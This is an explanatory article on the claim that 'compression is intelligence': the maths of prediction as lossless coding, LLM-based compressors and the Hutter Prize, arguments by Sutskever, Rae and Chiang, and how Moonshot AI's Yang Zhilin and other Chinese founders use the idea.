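# "Compression is intelligence" (压缩即智能): the claim and its use by Chinese AI founders

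## How predicting text amounts to compressing it

"Compression is intelligence" (压缩即智能) is a slogan for the view that the fewer bits a system needs to store data without loss, the better it understands that data. Adherents use it to explain why large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do so much when they are trained mostly to predict text. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. Researchers at OpenAI adopted it for language models, and several founders of Chinese AI companies followed, above all Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

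The slogan conflates three claims. The coding identity is the mathematical fact that any system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text can be used to compress the text losslessly (so that the original can be recovered exactly), with a compressed size equal to the system's total prediction error in bits. The measurement claim is that a model's capability can be measured by how well it compresses text. The sufficiency claim is that compressing enough data well enough produces general intelligence.

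Only the coding identity is a theorem. The measurement claim needs experiments that compare compression with ability, and the sufficiency claim is a prediction about where training leads. One can accept the theorem and reject the other two claims. Jian Li's Tsinghua University lecture slides, *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, set out the equivalence of prediction and compression and later add "Compression ≠ AGI!!" (artificial general intelligence). Jian Li thinks the slogan is right about inductive inference, which means finding patterns in existing data, but leaves out whatever drives an agent to explore and gather new data.

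### Prediction error in bits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, a task called next-token prediction. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

Training lowers the model's loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, a token given 1/4 adds two, and a token the model was certain of adds none. Perplexity is two to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

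The unit is bits because −log₂ *p* is also the ideal length of a code for an event with probability *p*, a result that dates to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. If the text follows a distribution *p* and the model predicts *q*, the average code length is H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*), as Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas explain in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026). The first term is the entropy, the randomness in the text itself, and no lossless code can go below it on average. The second is the extra length caused by the model's errors, the only part that better training can remove.

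### Arithmetic coding

An ideal length of 2.32 bits can't be sent directly, because a sender can only transmit whole bits. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The slice for the actual first token becomes the new interval. The sender then runs the model again, divides the new interval among the possible second tokens, and repeats the process until the message ends. Finally, the sender transmits enough binary digits to identify a number in the last interval.

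Suppose the model gives the token "cat" a probability of 0.2, and the tokens listed before it have probabilities that add up to 0.4. "Cat" then occupies the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and its ideal code length is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.32 bits. Each binary digit halves the range that a code denotes, and the code for "cat" must denote a range within its interval. The code 100 denotes 0.5 to 0.625, which extends past 0.6. The code 1000 denotes 0.5 to 0.5625, which fits, so "cat" needs 4 bits when sent alone.

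The rounding wastes little because it happens only once per message. If the second token also has the slice from 0.4 to 0.6, the interval shrinks to 0.48 to 0.52, and the six-digit code 100000 fits inside it. Coding the two tokens separately would take eight digits. In general, the code is at most one bit longer than the ideal length rounded up, so the overhead stays below 2 bits however long the message is. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) add in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the limited precision of real computers makes the code only negligibly longer.

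If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.2, they take about 23.2 bits to encode. A better model that gives each of the same tokens a probability of 0.8 encodes them in about 3.2 bits, which makes the message about seven times shorter. The first model has a perplexity of 5 on this text, and the second has a perplexity of 1.25.

The receiver needs an identical copy of the model. It runs the model with no context and obtains the same division of the interval. The transmitted number falls in the slice for "cat", so the receiver writes down "cat", feeds it to the model to get the second division, and continues until it reaches an end marker. It recovers the text exactly, even where the model predicted badly, because a bad prediction only makes the code longer. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) explains that the sender has the whole text and can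 in principle score every position at once, while the receiver has to go token by token because it must recover each token before it can predict the next.

Conversely, any compressor can be used as a predictor, by treating the continuations that would add the fewest bits to the compressed file as the most likely. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to fill in the missing halves of photographs, and the results were mostly noise. The theorem applies to gzip as fully as to a language model, which is a reason not to conclude much about understanding from the theorem alone.

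### Two ways of counting the model

So far, we have assumed that the receiver already has the model, so its size doesn't count toward the compressed total. Whether it should count depends on what one wants to know, and including it can make a very good compressor a very poor one.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several ways of accounting for the model when measuring compressed size. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the trained weights (the model's parameters) and then the data encoded using them, so the total size includes both. This follows the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of data is the one that makes that total smallest.

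The other way is prequential coding, in which the sender transmits the training code instead of the trained weights. Both sides start with the same untrained network. The sender uses it to encode the first stretch of data, which takes many bits, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train the network on that stretch in exactly the same way and repeat the process with the improved network for each later stretch, so they end up with the same trained model. The total compressed size is the size of the training code plus the loss on each stretch, measured before the network trained on it.

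The number of bits needed depends heavily on the choice of code. Blier and Ollivier compared codes for sending the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to someone who already has the images. Without any learning, this takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with a standard network takes more than 8.6 million bits, over 40 times as many, while a prequential code takes 4,100.

Prequential coding counts the model's description length indirectly, because the model's poor early predictions make the code longer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the final model's description length as the area between the curve of loss against data seen and the level where the loss settles. A network with a vast number of parameters can therefore have a short description if it learns quickly. Jack Rae, then at OpenAI, used this way of counting to argue for large models. The receiver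 must repeat the entire training run to decode the data, so with a large language model this would be an absurd way to send a file. It makes more sense as a measure of how much regularity a learner has found in its data.

When someone uses a finished model to compress new files, the compressed size has to include the model's weights. Bellard's *ts_zip*, a compressor built on a small language model, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 135 MB, against 213 MB for the conventional program xz. Its model has 169 million parameters at one byte each, so including the weights brings its total to 304 MB, which is larger than xz's.

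### A text model on images and sound

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, brought the coding identity to wide attention in 2023 with an experiment that used a language model to compress other kinds of data. They combined Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte of images and a gigabyte of recorded speech. They cut both into 2,048-byte pieces to fit the model's short context window. Each image piece was a small greyscale patch.

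Chinchilla reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla, which do not match its table of results.) The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it must have picked up the statistics of each piece from the bytes it had already read. Random data did not shrink, as expected. Much smaller networks trained only on Wikipedia did badly, and one more than doubled the size of the images.

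The team then added the model's parameters to the compressed size. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, which brought the total for the images to about 14,000% of their original size. Chinchilla beats PNG by 10.5 percentage points, so at that rate it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of images before the savings matched the size of its weights. The same holds for text. Chinchilla reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 83 MB, not counting its weights. Hurwitz and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, the best program on a public benchmark reduces the same amount of Wikipedia to 97 MB, counting the program itself. Contests such as the Hutter Prize require entrants to include the program's size.

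Small models can also beat standard compression formats. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of at most about 40 MB on 165 GB of data and tested them on a gigabyte of data they had not seen. With the weights counted in the compressed size, the networks reduced audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But they failed on any kind of data absent from their training, so a model trained on text seems to need to be large to compress images and sound.

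Even large text-trained models now look less able to compress audio than they did in the 2023 experiment. That experiment used 8-bit speech, and almost nobody distributes recordings at that quality. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) tested Llama 2, a text-trained model, on better recordings. On the same speech collection at 16 bits, FLAC shrank the files by a factor of 1.74 and Llama 2 by 1.64. Llama 2 compressed less than FLAC on every dataset but one. Models that the team trained on audio did beat FLAC at 8 and 16 bits, but not at 24, possibly because the finest bits of such recordings are largely noise, which can't be predicted.

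### Models trained on the data at hand

If a text model compresses images this well, a model trained on images should do better. *Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes LMCompress, a system built on that premise. The team, from several Chinese institutes and the University of Waterloo in Canada, published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Lossless data compression by large models*. LMCompress uses an image model for pictures and video frames, an audio model for sound, and a language model with extra training on medical or legal text for documents in those fields. Arithmetic coding then uses each model's predictions to compress the data. The table gives compressed size as a share of the original.

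| Data | LMCompress | Best conventional method tested | Encoding time, LMCompress v. conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 14.6% | 31.2% (JPEG-XL) | 12.9 hours v. 96 seconds |
| High-resolution video | 15.3% | 21.7% (H.265) | 144 hours v. 30 seconds |
| Speech | 18.3% | 25.4% (OptimFROG) | 4.6 v. 8.9 minutes |
| Medical abstracts | 9.1% | 25.1% (zpaq) | 51 v. 4.6 minutes |
| Legal texts | 4.9% | 15.9% (zpaq) | 100 v. 5.9 minutes |

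These margins are large, but the rates leave out the size of the models themselves, because the team intends the method for a link with a large model already installed at both ends. The conventional programs could also have done better, since zpaq reaches 18.9% on the medical abstracts when they are compressed as one file. The times cover only encoding, which is easier than decoding. *Waiting to Decompress*, by Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, estimates that at current prices, compressing text with language models would take 10 years to repay its computing cost in saved storage fees, or 120 years if the alternative is an ordinary compressor.

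Li and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that better understanding leads to better compression, but their experiments did not measure understanding separately. They varied whether a model had trained on the kind of data being compressed. Such training usually helped, though it made almost no difference for the medical abstracts (9.08% without it, 9.06% with it). Entropy is a lower bound for every lossless code, as the derivation in the published supplement shows, so the 2024 draft is wrong to describe the method as "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound". LMCompress outperforms other programs that have poorer models of the data.

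### Keeping two copies identical

The theorem assumes that sender and receiver compute exactly the same probabilities, but on real hardware they often do not. A graphics processor rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends partly on how many requests the machine processes together, called the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies variation in batch size as the largest source of the problem. These differences hardly matter for a chatbot, but in arithmetic coding a tiny shift in one boundary can make the receiver pick the wrong token. That token then becomes part of the context for the next prediction, and the rest of the message is decoded incorrectly. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), many earlier studies missed this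 because they compressed and decompressed on a single machine.

A group at the University of Washington ran into the obstacle when one of its members asked whether they could build a compressor out of a language model. About a year later, in September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab released routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, and in October the group published its compressor, LLMc. UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a further precaution. LLMc ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely and stores the rank of the right one, usually a small whole number, instead of coding with the probabilities themselves. Small numerical errors seldom change a ranking. But ranks don't record how confident the model was, so the file size no longer tracks the loss exactly. LLMc still beats ZIP and LZMA on Wikipedia, stories and scientific abstracts, though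 it runs more slowly than either.

Bellard's ts_zip computes its model identically on any hardware, so the compressor and decompressor get the same predictions. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (Hu and Tang, 2026) instead presents a code that still decodes correctly when the two sets of predictions differ, as long as the differences stay within a certified pattern.

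## From the Hutter Prize to OpenAI, and from OpenAI to China

The idea of testing intelligence by compression is older than large language models. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes compression programs, proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. He observed that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same world knowledge as completing "Roses are ___". A compressor has to complete sentences like that throughout a text, and its score is the size of the compressed file, so nobody has to judge a conversation.

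Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, later argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. Suppose a machine could compute the exact probability of every possible stretch of human conversation. It could then compute the probability of an answer A to a question Q as P(QA)/P(Q), the probability of the whole exchange divided by that of the question. If it drew its answers from this distribution, it would reply as people do, and a judge could not tell it from a person. The reasoning holds for a perfect model, but it doesn't establish how close an imperfect one must come to pass the test.

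Mahoney took human performance as the standard. In experiments by Claude Shannon, and later by Cover and King, people guessed or bet on the next letter of an English text. The results put the entropy of English at no more than 1.3 bits per character, for text reduced to 26 letters and the space. No compression program had reached that figure by 1999. *LLMZip* (2023) reported 0.71 bits per character on text in the same reduced alphabet, using arithmetic coding with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. That result excludes the size of the model, and LLaMA's training data appear to have included Wikipedia, the source of the test text.

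### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of ideal agents, started a prize for compressing Wikipedia. His theory defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The ideal agent considers every program whose output matches what it has observed. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so the shortest programs count most. It then uses the weighted predictions to choose the action with the highest expected reward. The agent can't be built, because nobody can compute the weighted predictions of all these programs.

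Popular accounts of the theory often drop the reward. *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006), posted when the prize began, reposts a passage from Mahoney's rationale that credits Hutter with proving that finding a rational agent's optimal behaviour is equivalent to compressing its observations. In his FAQ on the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page, Hutter names two ingredients of intelligence, compression and the maximisation of utility. Compression tells the agent what to expect, but the agent also needs goals and a way to plan towards them. Yet the same page includes the statement "Lossless compression implies AI", which is much stronger than anything the theory proves about a real program.

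Hutter expects the best compression to need understanding, and one of the page's examples shows why. The example is a Wikipedia sentence about HTML and XML with twelve words blanked out. Someone who knows no English can guess that some blanks repeat nearby words. An English speaker can fill in several more from grammar and meaning, and someone who works with markup languages can supply "SGML". The more of these blanks a reader can fill, the fewer words have to be stored for that reader to recover the sentence.

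The prize began with a €50,000 fund for compressing the first 100 MB of an English Wikipedia file. Hutter raised both amounts tenfold in 2020. An entrant who improves on the record by at least 1% now receives the same percentage of €500,000. Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entry's size includes both the compressor and the compressed file, which must unpack itself without outside data. Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk but no graphics processor (GPU), and it must finish in about 50 hours on the organisers' test machines.

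As of June 2026, the record was 110,793,128 bytes, a 9.03-fold compression that Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll achieved in September 2024 and for which they received €7,950. The Hutter Prize has paid €29,945 in total, according to its page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The record is only 5% smaller than the 2019 baseline. Another entry, *cmix-obias*, appeared in 2026 and, like its predecessors, builds on a long series of earlier compressors. Based on Shannon's lower estimate for English, Hutter suggests on the page that people might be able to compress the file to 75 MB.

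### Why large language models can't enter

Counting the program's size stops entrants from hiding the text inside the decompressor. It also rules out large pretrained models. At two bytes per parameter, LLaMA-7B takes up 14 GB, which is over 120 times the size of the winning entry and more than the permitted memory. Even a model that predicted Wikipedia perfectly would lose if it had more than about 110 million parameters at one byte each.

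Tsai (2026) tried to reduce this overhead and compressed the prize's file to about 18% of its original size, counting the model. Tsai describes this as the best such result for a language model without further training, but the 5.6-fold compression is well behind the prize record. Excluding the model, the listed rate is 8.5%, or nearly 12-fold.

An entrant can avoid sending trained weights by using prequential coding, in which the network learns from the file as it goes. On his page, Hutter recommends this for neural networks but adds that large ones are too slow to meet the time limit. Mahoney runs a parallel contest, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, on the same file without the hardware limits. The leader in March 2026 was Bellard's nncp, a compressor built on a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), which compressed the file to 107.3 MB, including the program.

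A more recent entry combines training in advance with learning during compression. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a small pretrained transformer compressed to 4.33 MB, about one bit per parameter. The program copies the transformer's two layers into twelve, making a network of 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it works through the file, so only the small starting model has to be stored with the compressed text. The total is 105.4 MB, the best result for a program that relies on a neural network alone. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, reports that the program takes about a week on two Nvidia B200s and that a dozen hybrid compressors, which mix a network's predictions with those of other methods, do better.

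The contest has therefore had little to do with the systems that made its founding idea famous. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, because the model's size counts towards the score and a gigabyte of text is far too little to offset the size of a useful model. A model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits more per byte needs 800 TB of text to offset its extra size. The essay proposes letting models of any size predict future edits to Wikipedia. Their size would not need to count, because entrants couldn't have memorised text that did not yet exist.

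### Sutskever's argument

OpenAI's interest in compression came from a different problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist at the time, described it in August 2023 in "An Observation on Generalization", a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The ideas were about seven years old by then, and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that Sutskever was not free to discuss much of OpenAI's newer research.

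The talk starts by contrasting supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Statistical theory guarantees that if the model does well on enough examples for its flexibility, it will also do well on new ones of the same kind. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels. The model might learn to predict the next word or pixel, and its developers then use it for something else, such as classifying reviews. *An Observation on Generalization* (Kim, 2024), a set of slides for a reading group on the talk, describes the difficulty as optimising one objective for the sake of a different one. The theory of supervised learning does not explain why that should work.

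Sutskever's answer is to imagine compressing two datasets together. Let X be a large unlabelled collection, such as ordinary English prose, and Y the data for the task of interest, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. A good compressor given both as a single file will use patterns it found in X to shorten Y. Writing |C(X)| for the compressed size of X, we get:

|C(X, Y)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)| + a small constant

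The gap between the two sides measures the structure that the datasets share. If X compresses to 500 MB alone, Y to 10 MB alone and the two together to 504 MB, then compressing them together saves 6 of the 10 MB that Y would have needed. Unsupervised learning helps to the extent that such savings exist, and a learner is successful if no other method could have saved much more. Sutskever calls the shortfall from the best possible use of X the learner's regret.

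The best possible compressor would find every pattern. Its output has a length given by the Kolmogorov complexity K(X), the length of the shortest program that outputs X. For any real compressor C:

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + the length of the decompressor + a constant

The proof is that the decompressor with the compressed file attached is a program that outputs X, so the shortest such program can't be longer. The same reasoning applies to K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. A learner that reached this length would have extracted everything in X that is relevant to Y, so its regret would be as low as possible.

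No algorithm can compute K in general, and an ordinary network can't take an entire training set as input to compress Y. Sutskever addresses the second problem with another standard result, that K(X, Y) equals K(X) + K(Y|X) apart from a comparatively tiny term. Compressing X and Y together is therefore enough, since doing so already uses X to shorten Y. For a model that assigns probabilities, this means minimizing the total loss over all the data, which is how developers already train language models.

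The proof does not cover the step from the ideal compressor to a neural network. For that step, Sutskever argues that a network is a kind of computer, its weights are the program, and training searches for a good program. A large network can imitate a smaller one, much as the shortest program can do no worse than any particular compressor. But no theorem guarantees that training finds a program anywhere near the shortest. The constants in the inequalities can also be large for datasets of realistic size. Finally, regret only measures a learner against other ways of using X, so even the best possible learner will do badly at Y if X contains little that bears on Y.

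Sutskever cited iGPT, a model OpenAI published in 2020, as evidence. It learned to predict each pixel in an image from the ones before it. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal activity, to test whether the network had learned to tell cats from trucks without labels. The classifier became more accurate as the network's loss on pixels fell. It reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

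This is good evidence that learning to predict pixels can teach a network about objects, but it only partly supports the theory. The theory concerns how many bits Y takes, and Sutskever acknowledged that it does not explain why a *linear* classifier can extract the answer. The iGPT researchers also found that larger models classified better than smaller ones at the same loss, so loss alone did not determine what the network had learned.

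### Rae's case for large models

Jack Rae, who was also at OpenAI then, gave a talk called "Compression for AGI" in February 2023, six months before Sutskever's. In the announcement, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Fu (2023) gives Rae's thesis that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are beginning to confirm a hypothesis more than 70 years old: statistical models that compress their data better also learn more from it.

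Rae based the case on minimum description length and illustrated it with translation. One program looks up every sentence in a huge dictionary of sentence pairs. It translates those sentences perfectly but cannot translate any others. Another program stores a vocabulary and the rules of grammar. It is far shorter and can translate sentences that nobody has written before. If both reproduce the same examples, Rae would credit the shorter one with more understanding, and would expect the shortest possible program to generalise best.

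A language model with billions of weights looks more like the gigantic dictionary. Rae instead counted its size prequentially, as the training code plus the sum of the losses during training. Rae applied this to LLaMA, which Meta had released a few days before. Meta trained both the 33-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the larger one had the lower loss. By this count, the larger model gives the shorter description of the data, although it has twice as many weights.

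This removes the objection that large models must be poor compressors, provided the model trains on each text only once. If a text is repeated, the network may have memorised it, and a low loss on it is then poor evidence of how well the network generalises. Rae also accepted that compression has limits as a route to general intelligence. Modelling every pixel of every video might take too much computation for what a system would learn from it, and some useful knowledge never appears in recorded data, so the system would have to learn it by acting.

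### Chiang's blurry JPEG

In February 2023, a few weeks before Rae's talk, the writer Ted Chiang used compression to argue that people were overestimating ChatGPT. His *New Yorker* essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" begins with a photocopier that changed the figures on a floor plan. To save memory, the machine stored one copy of labels that looked alike, and it printed the same area for three rooms of different sizes. Because the copy was sharp, nobody could tell by looking at it that anything was missing. Chiang thought ChatGPT's fabrications were the same kind of error, because the model keeps an approximation of the web and fills the gaps with plausible text.

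On this account, the information lost in compression makes the model look more intelligent than it is. A student who paraphrases a textbook seems to understand it better than one who recites it word for word, which can be done without understanding. ChatGPT usually can't recite its sources, so it paraphrases them, and readers take that for understanding.

Chiang agreed with Hutter that the best way to compress a file containing a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. He doubted that language models had worked out those rules, because GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, often failed to add large numbers. Later models largely overcame that weakness, so this part of his argument is out of date.

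Rae replied that the comparison with JPEG, a lossy image format, misdescribes training. Training minimises the length of a lossless code, from which arithmetic coding can recover every token. Hutter similarly argues on his page that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by storing a list of its errors.

Rae's reply is correct about training, but Chiang was writing about a chatbot. ChatGPT's users get a model without the code that would correct its predictions, and the weights alone can't reproduce all the text it trained on. The chatbot therefore works from a lossy record even though its training objective is lossless compression, so Rae's reply doesn't refute Chiang's explanation of fabricated answers.

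### The argument reaches Chinese readers

Chinese technologists took up these ideas within weeks. They often credit Sutskever with saying that anyone who can compress information efficiently must already have gained knowledge, but the wording seems to come from Lu Qi, a former Microsoft and Baidu executive who runs the start-up investor MiraclePlus (奇绩创坛). Lu explained OpenAI's thinking in widely read talks in the spring of 2023.

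If so, the line is a paraphrase, and it can't derive from the Simons Institute talk, which came months later. Sutskever had already said something related in public. *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* quotes a conversation from March 2023 in which he described a network as learning "a compressed, abstract, usable representation". That describes what networks learn, whereas the version that circulated in Chinese is a general rule about compression and knowledge.

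In 2023 Zhang Junlin, who led AI development at the social media company Weibo, published the fullest early treatment of the claim in Chinese, a long essay on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Zhang asks why a model trained only to predict the next token should show intelligence. The essay opens with the octopus test, a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never seen any of the things the messages refer to. Zhang asks readers whether GPT-4 is such an octopus. Zhang places Yann LeCun and Noam Chomsky among those who deny that such training can produce intelligence, and OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton on the other side.

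Zhang sides with OpenAI, and one section of the essay bears the slogan 压缩即智能. DataFunTalk's English summary, *Why GPT Can Exhibit Intelligence Through Next‑Token Prediction*, gives the core argument that predicting the next token is a form of lossless compression and that a model's compression efficiency reflects its intelligence. The essay then surveys research into how networks store facts and into circuits, the groups of connected units that carry out particular tasks. This research matters to Zhang's case because it is a search for understanding inside the model, which the compression figures alone could not reveal.

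Zhang compares a compression of about 14-fold for LLaMA with 8.7-fold for the Hutter Prize record of the time to show how far language models had come. The LLaMA figure is plausible. At about four bytes per token, 1.4 trillion tokens come to 5.6 TB, and a 14-fold compression would reduce this to 400 GB, or about 2.3 bits per token. But the two figures describe different files, so we can't use them to measure how much better LLaMA is.

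About a quarter of the prize's file consists of tables, links and other markup, whereas LLaMA trained mostly on web pages, with some code, books and scientific papers. LLaMA also had several thousand times as much text, so its poor early predictions raised its average loss less. Its training went over Wikipedia and the books more than twice, which lowers the average loss for the reason given above. The prize's entrants had only a single processor core and 10 GB of memory. When neural networks learn from scratch, or nearly so, on the prize's own file, their advantage is much smaller: nncp compresses it 9.3-fold and tufazip 9.5-fold, both with far more computing power than the rules allow.

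Zhang is more careful about the word "lossless". Zhang explains in the essay that the model alone is a lossy compressor, since its best guess at the next token is often wrong, and that arithmetic coding encodes the difference between the prediction and the actual text. This distinction separates Rae's account of training from Chiang's account of the chatbot, and the short form of the slogan leaves it out.

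By October 2023 Chinese writers were also asking whether lossless compression gives a model any understanding of what it stores. Proginn's *背诵不等于理解,深度解析大模型背后的知识储存与提取* ("Reciting is not understanding...", 2023) reports a study by Zhu Zeyuan of Meta and Li Yuanzhi of the university MBZUAI. They found that a model can memorise its training text completely and still fail to answer simple questions about it, even after further training on how to answer. Making the model larger or training it longer did not fix this. The model could reliably retrieve a fact only if the original training text had stated it several times in sufficiently varied ways.

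## What Yang Zhilin and other Chinese founders argue

Yang Zhilin studied computer science at Tsinghua University, worked on early transformer language models as an intern at Google, and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. He founded Moonshot AI in March 2023. O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

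Yang explained his reasoning in two interviews in February 2024, one with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology research account, and one with Tencent News. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates the Overseas Unicorn interview into English. Yang talks about "lossless compression" in both interviews, but neither contains the slogan "compression is intelligence".

### From probability to general intelligence

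Yang told Tencent News that he settled on language models in 2017, when they were mainly used to help speech recognition software choose the most likely transcript. He saw language modeling as a more general problem, because language is a projection of the world and a model of language is therefore already a partial model of the world. He reasoned that if tokens could also represent images, files and everything else, the model could assign a probability to anything that happens, and every problem would become one of estimating probabilities.

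A good model should be confident only where the data allow it. Asked for the capital of China, a model can give over 99% probability to the first character of "Beijing", which then takes about 0.01 bits to encode. The next word of a novel is much harder to predict, so the model should spread the probability over many words. Yang described lossless compression as learning what is certain in a chaotic environment. His extreme case is an arithmetic sequence, in which the first two numbers determine all the others. Real data also contain noise, called entropy in information theory, which the model should represent with probabilities.

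The rest of the argument came up when Tencent News asked about Sora, the video generator that OpenAI had just announced. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Modelling the probability of videos is lossless compression, just as next-token prediction is for text.
2. A model that compresses well enough can explain everything that can be explained.
3. Video models compress the world itself. Text models compress human behaviour, which has already passed through the brain, the only thing known to produce intelligence.
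4. Next-token prediction combined with scaling is the one approach that has worked in AI, and it will work for everything else once the tokens are general enough.

Asked how likely it was that the scaling law would ultimately fail, Yang answered "About 0".

The first step is the coding identity, which holds for any kind of data. The second depends on what "explain" means. If it means finding every regularity that could shorten the data, a perfect compressor explains everything by definition, but nobody can build one, and we can't tell from the definition how close a trained network will get. If it means knowing why things happen, good compression may not be enough. A model can save bits by learning that barometers fall before storms without learning that pushing the needle down won't bring rain, since weather records would rarely contain such a test.

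The third step is a reason to expect a lot from text, but it also weakens the slogan. If text is valuable because intelligent beings wrote it, then what a model learns depends on both what it compresses and how well.

The fourth step is a forecast, and Yang's near-certainty about it is less bold than it sounds. When Tencent News asked how to stop models from making things up, he replied that the answer was still a scaling law, but one that scales something different. If the law can apply to scaling almost anything, the failure of any particular method, including next-token prediction, wouldn't disprove it.

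### LeCun's objection and the water glass

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had published research with Yang during Yang's doctorate. In a post on 18 February 2024, he called generating pixels to model the world "wasteful and doomed to failure". He compared it to "analysis by synthesis", a largely abandoned approach in which a system interprets an image by trying to generate it. LeCun argued that generation works for text because text has a finite number of symbols, so a model can give each possible next symbol a probability. He thought that handling uncertainty this way was intractable for continuous input with many dimensions, such as video.

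Yang replied that video and text models do the same thing, since both compress their data by modeling probabilities. He also suspected that a model that cannot generate well cannot compress well. He thought that LeCun had identified real limitations, but that more general tokens would overcome them without a new framework.

The reply is correct about the objective. It also partly answers the charge of intractability, because digital video is discrete. Each colour value in an ordinary file is one of 256 numbers, and a model can predict these values one at a time, as iGPT did with simplified pixels.

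But the reply doesn't address the charge of waste. One frame of high-definition video contains about 6.2 million colour values, and one second at 24 frames per second contains about 149 million. At the time, Kimi could take in 200,000 Chinese characters. Yang partly acknowledged this problem in the Overseas Unicorn interview, where he said that predicting everything in sequence gives up some efficiency for generality. He regarded the tokenizer, which turns raw data into tokens, as a core unsolved problem for 2024.

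In the same interview, Yang used a water glass to explain what a model should learn from a picture. The glass may be green or red, but its colour doesn't change its shape. The model should therefore concentrate on the shape and treat the colour as a matter of probability.

This is sensible advice, but the loss doesn't reflect it. If green and red are equally likely and nothing else in the picture indicates the colour, encoding it takes one bit, however much the model is trained. Such noise does little harm, since it adds the same amount to every model's score. The problem is details that are predictable but unimportant. Suppose one model saves 1,000 bits by predicting the grain of the wooden table, and another saves 20 bits by predicting that the water will stay inside the glass. The first model compresses better, but a robot pouring the water needs the second.

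Some bits therefore matter more than others, and a count of bits doesn't reflect this. Yang could answer that a large enough model would learn both the grain and the behaviour of water. That may be true, but a model of limited size will tend to learn whatever saves the most bits, which is close to LeCun's complaint. To say that the shape matters more than the colour, Yang has to appeal to what people want to do with the glass.

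### Lossless long context

Yang also used "lossless compression" in a different sense, to describe Kimi's ability to recall details from a long document. Moonshot launched Kimi in October 2023 as an assistant that could read unusually long texts. A user could give it 50 CVs and ask it to pick out the suitable candidates. Yang said its "lossless long-context technology" outperformed OpenAI's models in many situations.

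"Lossless" here means that the model can accurately use the text it is given. Unlike lossless compression in the strict sense, this doesn't guarantee that the text can be recovered exactly. Keeping a text in a model's context also doesn't normally make it smaller. LLaMA-7B, for example, stores about half a megabyte of intermediate results for each token, while a token is only about four bytes of text.

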